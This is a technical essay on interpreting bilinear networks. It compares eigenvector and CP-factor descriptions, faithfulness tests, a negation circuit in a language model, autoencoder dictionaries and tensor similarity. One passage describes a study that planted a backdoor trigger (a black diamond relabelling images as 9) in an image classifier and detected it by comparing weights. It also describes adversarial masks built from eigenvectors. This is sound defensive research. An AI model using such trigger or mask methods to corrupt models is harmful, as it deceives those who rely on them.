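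The factors would count as more localised if both measures were lower for them than for the eigenvectors in nearly every run, at several values of R. They should also agree between seeds about as well as the leading eigenvectors do, with similarities near 0.8 or 0.9, because localised factors that differed from seed to seed would be only one convenient description among many. If the factors became localised only after adding a sparsity penalty, the localisation would be due to the penalty.

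## Do the factors explain what the model does?

Whether a factor looks like a pen stroke or like noise does not show how much it affects the network's output. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an explanation can fit a model. A behaviourally faithful explanation gives the same outputs as the model, and an explanatorily faithful one also goes through the same intermediate steps. According to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi), explanations of neural networks should also describe causes and be falsifiable, meaning that they make predictions that could turn out wrong.

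In practice, one can test an explanation in four ways:

- Intervention: removing a component changes the output as the explanation predicts.
- Repetition: new training runs produce the same component.
- Sufficiency: a few components reproduce most of the behaviour.
- Known answer: if the network computes a known algorithm, the components reveal it.

Within a single layer, both CP components and eigenvectors pass the first test automatically. Removing component r lowers output k by exactly aₖᵣ(bᵣᵀx)(cᵣᵀx), and removing an eigenvector lowers it by λ(vᵀx)². No measurement could contradict these identities, so the test is informative only when the prediction comes from a description in words. For example, if a component supposedly detects the top stroke of a 5, removing it should lower the score of fives with that stroke and hardly affect other images.

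### Eigenvectors in image classifiers

Different training runs produce similar eigenvectors. Pearce and colleagues found cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 between runs (angles of about 37 to 26 degrees), averaged over all ten digits, with closer agreement in larger networks. The order of the leading eigenvectors was also consistent. Two random patterns of 784 pixels would typically have a similarity of only about 0.03, but digit-like patterns overlap in the middle of the image whatever they represent, so the similarity between eigenvectors for different digits would be a stricter baseline.

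The known-answer test comes from a public challenge that Stephen Casper set in 2023. He trained a network to label MNIST images as true or false by a hidden rule, and asked other researchers to find it. The label was "true" if an image closely resembled a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge, but they needed several methods, knowledge of the dataset and a hint.

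Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task, since their method doesn't work on the original architecture. They used the difference between the "true" and "false" outputs as the output direction and found one large positive eigenvalue. Its eigenvector v has positive weights where the target is bright and negative weights where it is dark, so vᵀx is strongly positive for an image like the target and strongly negative for an image like the target's negative. Squaring vᵀx gives both images a high score, so the hidden rule was visible in the weights without any data.

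The task suits eigenvectors unusually well, because its solution is close to a single square. It also can't show whether eigenvectors or CP factors explain more, since (vᵀx)² is a CP component whose two input factors both equal v. The two descriptions would differ for a hidden rule such as "these two patches match".

Pearce and colleagues also used eigenvectors to make a classifier fail. They built masks, fixed patterns to add to any image, from the weights alone, without training the masks or running the network. Adding an eigenvector itself would also have activated similar eigenvectors of other digits. They therefore took a set of leading eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … and used the pseudoinverse to find a mask m with

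vᵢᵀm = 1 and vⱼᵀm = 0 for every other j in the set

Adding ηm to an image changes the term λ(vᵢᵀx)² to λ(vᵢᵀx + η)² but does not change the terms of the other chosen eigenvectors. Masks for the digit 3 lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and the network misclassified more images as a 3. The masks had this effect even though training with input noise had made the network more robust.

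These masks are the study's closest thing to an intervention test. They show that the eigenvectors identify directions the network is sensitive to, but the control is weak because shuffling destroys all spatial structure. Masks of the same size made from random mixtures of leading eigenvectors would test whether the individual eigenvectors matter. The masks also show that appearance is weak evidence of function, since the eigenvector behind one of them resembles a 3, but the mask that steers the network towards 3 does not.

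A few eigenvectors per digit are enough for accuracy on average, but not always enough to explain a single decision. For one badly drawn 5, the positive eigenvectors supported 5, 6 and 8 about equally, and the network classified it as a 5 because the negative eigenvectors suppressed that digit least. Dooms and colleagues describe a similar case in their work on χ-nets. The most influential feature for an image of a 3 favoured the digit 9, but a long tail of weaker negative features outweighed it, so 3 scored slightly higher. Someone who looked only at the top few features would have predicted the wrong digit.

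### The negation circuit

The evidence that eigenvectors explain what the model does is weaker in language models. The clearest case is an output feature that promotes words like "good" after a negation. Its strongest interactions resemble a logical AND and are far larger than typical interactions between different features, which have a standard deviation of 0.004.

The two leading eigenvectors give the prediction

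0.62(vᵀx)² − 0.66(wᵀx)²

The two terms nearly cancel when only a sentiment feature is active, but the first becomes much larger when a negation feature is also active. This prediction had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual value across all inputs, and 0.76 where the feature was active. With linear rescaling, it can therefore account for about 44% and 58% of the variance, respectively. The two eigenvectors evidently capture the main mechanism but leave much of the variance unexplained.

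A second output feature in the layer promotes words like "bad" after a negation. Its output direction is nearly opposite to that of the first (cosine similarity −0.975). Reversing an output direction reverses the sign of its interaction matrix, so the two features should have nearly the same eigenvectors, with eigenvalues of opposite sign. In CP form, one component could contribute to both features, with a positive weight for one and a negative weight for the other.

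Pearce and colleagues report correlations for this circuit, not the effect of removing it. A direct test would be to subtract the two terms from the layer's output and check whether the model still predicts "good" after "not" in the same contexts.

The sufficiency test also depends on the choice of output directions. Pearce and colleagues trained five sparse autoencoders on the same layer of a 335-million-parameter model, each for twice as long as the one before, and approximated their features with two eigenvectors. The average correlation rose from 0.17 for the shortest training to 0.59 for the longest, while the autoencoders' own reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The layer's weights were the same in all five cases, so a poor approximation may result from the feature rather than from high-rank computation in the layer.

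### Stable subspaces with different dictionaries

The best evidence on whether CP-based descriptions are repeatable comes from the bilinear autoencoders of Dooms and colleagues. A model's full set of latents is called its dictionary. Some latents have appealing descriptions. One responds positively to "for instance" and "for example" and negatively to "for" in other contexts.

To test whether such latents are repeatable, Dooms and colleagues compared autoencoders that differed only in the strength of their sparsity penalty, which encourages each latent to respond to few inputs. They paired each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other to maximise total similarity. Individual latents agreed by only 15 to 50%, but the subspaces spanned by each autoencoder's latents agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Across different kinds of autoencoder, individual latents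 agreed even less, but the subspaces remained similar.

Different dictionaries can span the same subspace. For example, the functions x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ span the same space as

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and x₁x₂ − x₃x₄

because half the sum and half the difference of the second pair give back the first. But each function in one pair has a similarity of only 0.71 with its best match in the other.

The reconstruction error doesn't always favour one dictionary over another. Let W be the matrix with one flattened interaction matrix per row. The autoencoder multiplies the flattened input products by W and then by Wᵀ, so its output depends only on WᵀW. For any rotation U,

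(UW)ᵀ(UW) = WᵀUᵀUW = WᵀW

Every rotated dictionary therefore reconstructs the input equally well. In the quadratic version, where latents can mix components freely, only the sparsity penalty distinguishes between them. The atomic version rules out most rotations because each of its latents has only one component, but its latents still varied considerably.

Labelling a single latent or factor can therefore be misleading. Even if the label is correct, another autoencoder may divide the same subspace differently and have no such latent. It is more reliable to claim that the subspace contains a function with the described behaviour. One can check this by looking in a second autoencoder for a combination of latents that gives the same function. Dooms and colleagues likewise suggest asking which decomposition is easier to interpret instead of which is the true one.

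The result may be too pessimistic for classifiers. A digit classifier's outputs have fixed meanings, so training can't rotate them freely, and the factors have to produce ten particular scores. The autoencoders also differed in their penalties as well as in the outcome of training, so some of the disagreement could be due to the penalties. Dooms and colleagues leave removing latents and observing the effect on the language model to future work.

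### A known algorithm whose factors are not unique

Individual factors can differ between runs even when every run learns the same algorithm. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (*When Are Two Networks the Same?*, 2026) trained a bilinear layer with 64 hidden units to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Earlier research had shown that networks can solve this task by turning the numbers into angles α and β and adding the angles, with a full circle corresponding to 113.

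The layer needs the cosine and sine of the sum:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β
sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

Three components are enough to compute the cosine and sine of α + β. They compute p = cos α cos β, q = sin α sin β and r = (cos α + sin α)(cos β + sin β). Then cos(α + β) = p − q and sin(α + β) = r − p − q.

These components are not unique. Adding any angle φ to α and subtracting it from β leaves the sum unchanged but turns the input factors into different waves. Separate runs could therefore learn different factors for the same algorithm. Using eigenvectors doesn't solve this, because the interaction matrix for cos(α + β) has two pairs of equal eigenvalues, and rotating the eigenvectors within either pair gives equally valid ones. The frequency of the waves and the plane that the sine and cosine span stay the same, so repeatability tests should compare planes as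 well as single vectors.

### Why a ranking within one layer can mislead

In a deep network, the size of a component also says little about its effect on the final output. Suppose that the first layer computes h₁ = 10x₁x₂ and h₂ = x₃x₄, and the second computes

y = 0.001h₁² + h₂² = 0.1(x₁x₂)² + (x₃x₄)²

The component for h₁ is ten times larger than the other one in the first layer, but its term is ten times smaller than the other one in the whole network. Keeping only the largest component of the first layer would therefore lose most of the function. The ranking within the first layer is also arbitrary, because multiplying h₁ by 100 and dividing its weight in the second layer by 10,000 leaves the output unchanged.

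The method that Dooms and colleagues developed for χ-nets ranks directions by their effect on the whole network. It has three steps:

1. Orthogonalisation works from the input upwards. It writes the embedding matrix as a product RQ, where the rows of Q are perpendicular and have length one. The network keeps Q and moves R into the next layer, where it multiplies both copies of the input. After the same step for each flattened layer, everything that isn't orthogonal ends up in the output matrix.
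2. Diagonalisation works from the output downwards. At each connection between layers, it calculates a matrix whose eigenvectors are the directions to keep or delete. The eigenvalues measure how much each direction contributes to the weights of the whole network.
3. Truncation deletes the directions with the smallest eigenvalues and merges the remaining ones into the neighbouring layers.

The first step keeps the second one cheap. For the output matrix U, the matrix at the topmost connection is UᵀU. If H is the matrix for the connection above a layer, the matrix for the connection below it is

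G = Σₘ TₘᵀHTₘ

where Tₘ contains the layer's weights for a fixed m in its second input copy. The parts of the network below don't appear in the formula, because orthogonalisation has made them preserve lengths.

Dooms and colleagues compared this global ranking with a singular value decomposition (SVD) of each layer by itself. The table shows the effective number of dimensions at each connection of their three-layer SVHN network, which has 256 dimensions throughout.

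| Connection | Local SVD | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Layer 3 to output matrix | 229.2 | 5.7 |

None of the layers looks low-rank when judged on its own. Much of the contrast comes from the constant input, which dominates the first two layers. Without that input, the global method gives about 14 dimensions at every connection, still far fewer than 83 to 229.

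The global ranking is based on weights and doesn't account for how often inputs occur, so a direction that responds to images that never appear can rank highly. The ranking also doesn't fully predict how deleting dimensions affects the loss, which dipped after Dooms and colleagues had deleted about 90% of them. They are unsure why, but suspect that the network has a core that generalises and a long tail of spurious correlations, so that removing part of the tail disrupts the network but removing all of it helps.

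The method also scales poorly to wide networks because it works with each layer's full tensor. Its memory use grows with the cube of the width and its arithmetic with the fourth power, a size problem that the CP form avoids.

### Comparing functions instead of factors

Different factors can compute the same function, so it helps to compare layers using a measure that doesn't depend on the choice of factors. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues propose tensor similarity, which for a single bilinear layer is essentially the cosine similarity between two symmetrised interaction tensors. Suppose one layer computes x₁x₂ with L = (1, 0) and R = (0, 1), and another swaps L and R. Their input weights have a cosine similarity of 0, but their tensor similarity is 1.

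Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues prove that the similarity is 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other. They also derive a version that corresponds to the average agreement of the outputs on random inputs. For two outputs with symmetric interaction matrices Q and P and independent, normally distributed inputs of variance 1, the average product of the outputs is

2 tr(QP) + tr(Q) tr(P)

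where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. One can therefore calculate the agreement without drawing any samples.

The measure can detect changes that ordinary test images don't reveal. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained an SVHN classifier, then added a backdoor by stamping a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelling them as 9. The trigger worked on 96% of stamped images, while accuracy on clean test images was 81%. They then scored how well each kind of similarity separated the versions saved before the attack from those saved after it, by taking the average similarity within the two groups and subtracting the average similarity between them.

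| Comparison | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all digits | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

Stamped images separate the versions best, but using them requires knowing the trigger. Tensor similarity needs no images, and comparing the digits separately points to the 9, but not to the components or pixels responsible. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments demonstrate detecting changes more thoroughly than attributing them to parts of a model.

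On the addition task, comparing saved versions of the model divided training into three stages, which correspond to the initial weights, memorisation and the final solution. The frequencies kept changing after accuracy on unseen sums had jumped to 100%, and settled only near the end of training.

Tensor similarity can also check how much a simplified description leaves out. If one keeps only some of the eigenvectors of an interaction matrix, its plain cosine similarity with the original is

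√(Σ λᵢ² over the kept eigenvectors / Σ λᵢ² over all eigenvectors)

A value near 1 means the simplified function is nearly the same as the original on generic inputs. Photographs are not generic inputs, so test accuracy should accompany this value.

The guarantee is weaker for deep networks. The tensor of a whole network is too large to symmetrise, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues symmetrise each layer separately. As a result, two networks can compute the same function and still have a low similarity score. For example, one network computes h = x₁² + x₂² and outputs h². Another computes h₁ = x₁² − x₂² and h₂ = 2x₁x₂, and outputs h₁² + h₂². Both outputs equal (x₁² + x₂²)², but the interaction matrix of h is perpendicular to those of h₁ and h₂, so the layer-by-layer similarity is 0. A low score therefore doesn't prove that two deep networks compute different functions, although a high score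 is good evidence that they compute the same one.

### Explanations that add up

Compositional interpretability is a framework for judging whether descriptions of individual parts also explain the whole. In Gauderis and colleagues' version, a model has a structure, such as a list of components and their connections, and a meaning, which is the function each part computes. An explanation assigns a description to every part. Deriving these descriptions from the structure must give the same result as deriving them from what the parts compute.

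This rules out labels that merely sound plausible, but it allows empty ones such as "a mathematical function". Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require each description to be detailed enough to rebuild the part with an error of at most ε. For a CP layer, "detects curves" would not meet this requirement, but a sketch of the two input patterns together with the output weights could.

Components can nearly cancel, so a small percentage error in each can produce a large percentage error in their sum. In the earlier example of diverging components, two components contributed 102.01 and −100 to an output of 2.01. An error of 1% in each could change that output by about 2. The error allowed in each component should therefore be small compared with the output, not just with the component.

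In a two-page summary, Gauderis and colleagues prefer the shortest explanation that is accurate enough. They divide an explanation's length into an objective part, for representing the model, and a subjective part, for relating the model's components to human concepts. They propose rewriting a model into simpler components without changing its function, and state a condition under which this also shortens the complete explanation. The condition matters for CP models because fewer components can be harder to describe. For x₁² − x₂², for example, two single-input components may be easier to understand than one mixed component. The framework is useful for thinking about this choice, but it doesn't establish that low-rank CP models generally meet the condition.

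### The case for each description

Eigenvectors are better for questions about one output, because they are ordered by the size of their eigenvalues, have no cross terms and give the best approximation of the interaction matrix at every rank. Keeping only the first k changes the output by at most |λₖ₊₁|‖x‖², where λₖ₊₁ is the largest dropped eigenvalue in magnitude. Dropping CP components has no equally tight general bound, because the bound must add up the sizes of their separate effects, even when those effects would mostly cancel.

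CP factors are more useful than eigenvectors for questions about the whole layer. The layer computes with them directly, so a researcher can switch off one hidden unit in the running model and see the effect on every output. Removing one digit's eigenvector requires adding a term that corrects only that digit's score. CP factors also show which outputs share a component. One can combine the eigenvectors of all outputs into a single CP decomposition, but that decomposition would often repeat similar patterns for several digits.

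Pearce and colleagues expect eigenvectors to be harder to interpret when many eigenvalues are large, because eigenvectors must be perpendicular. They also warn that even a leading eigenvector may not represent a single concept. To address this, they suggest decomposing the interaction tensor into a sparse dictionary of vectors that don't have to be perpendicular. This dictionary would need the same repetition test as any other set of factors, since the autoencoder results show that a subspace can be stable when its dictionary is not.
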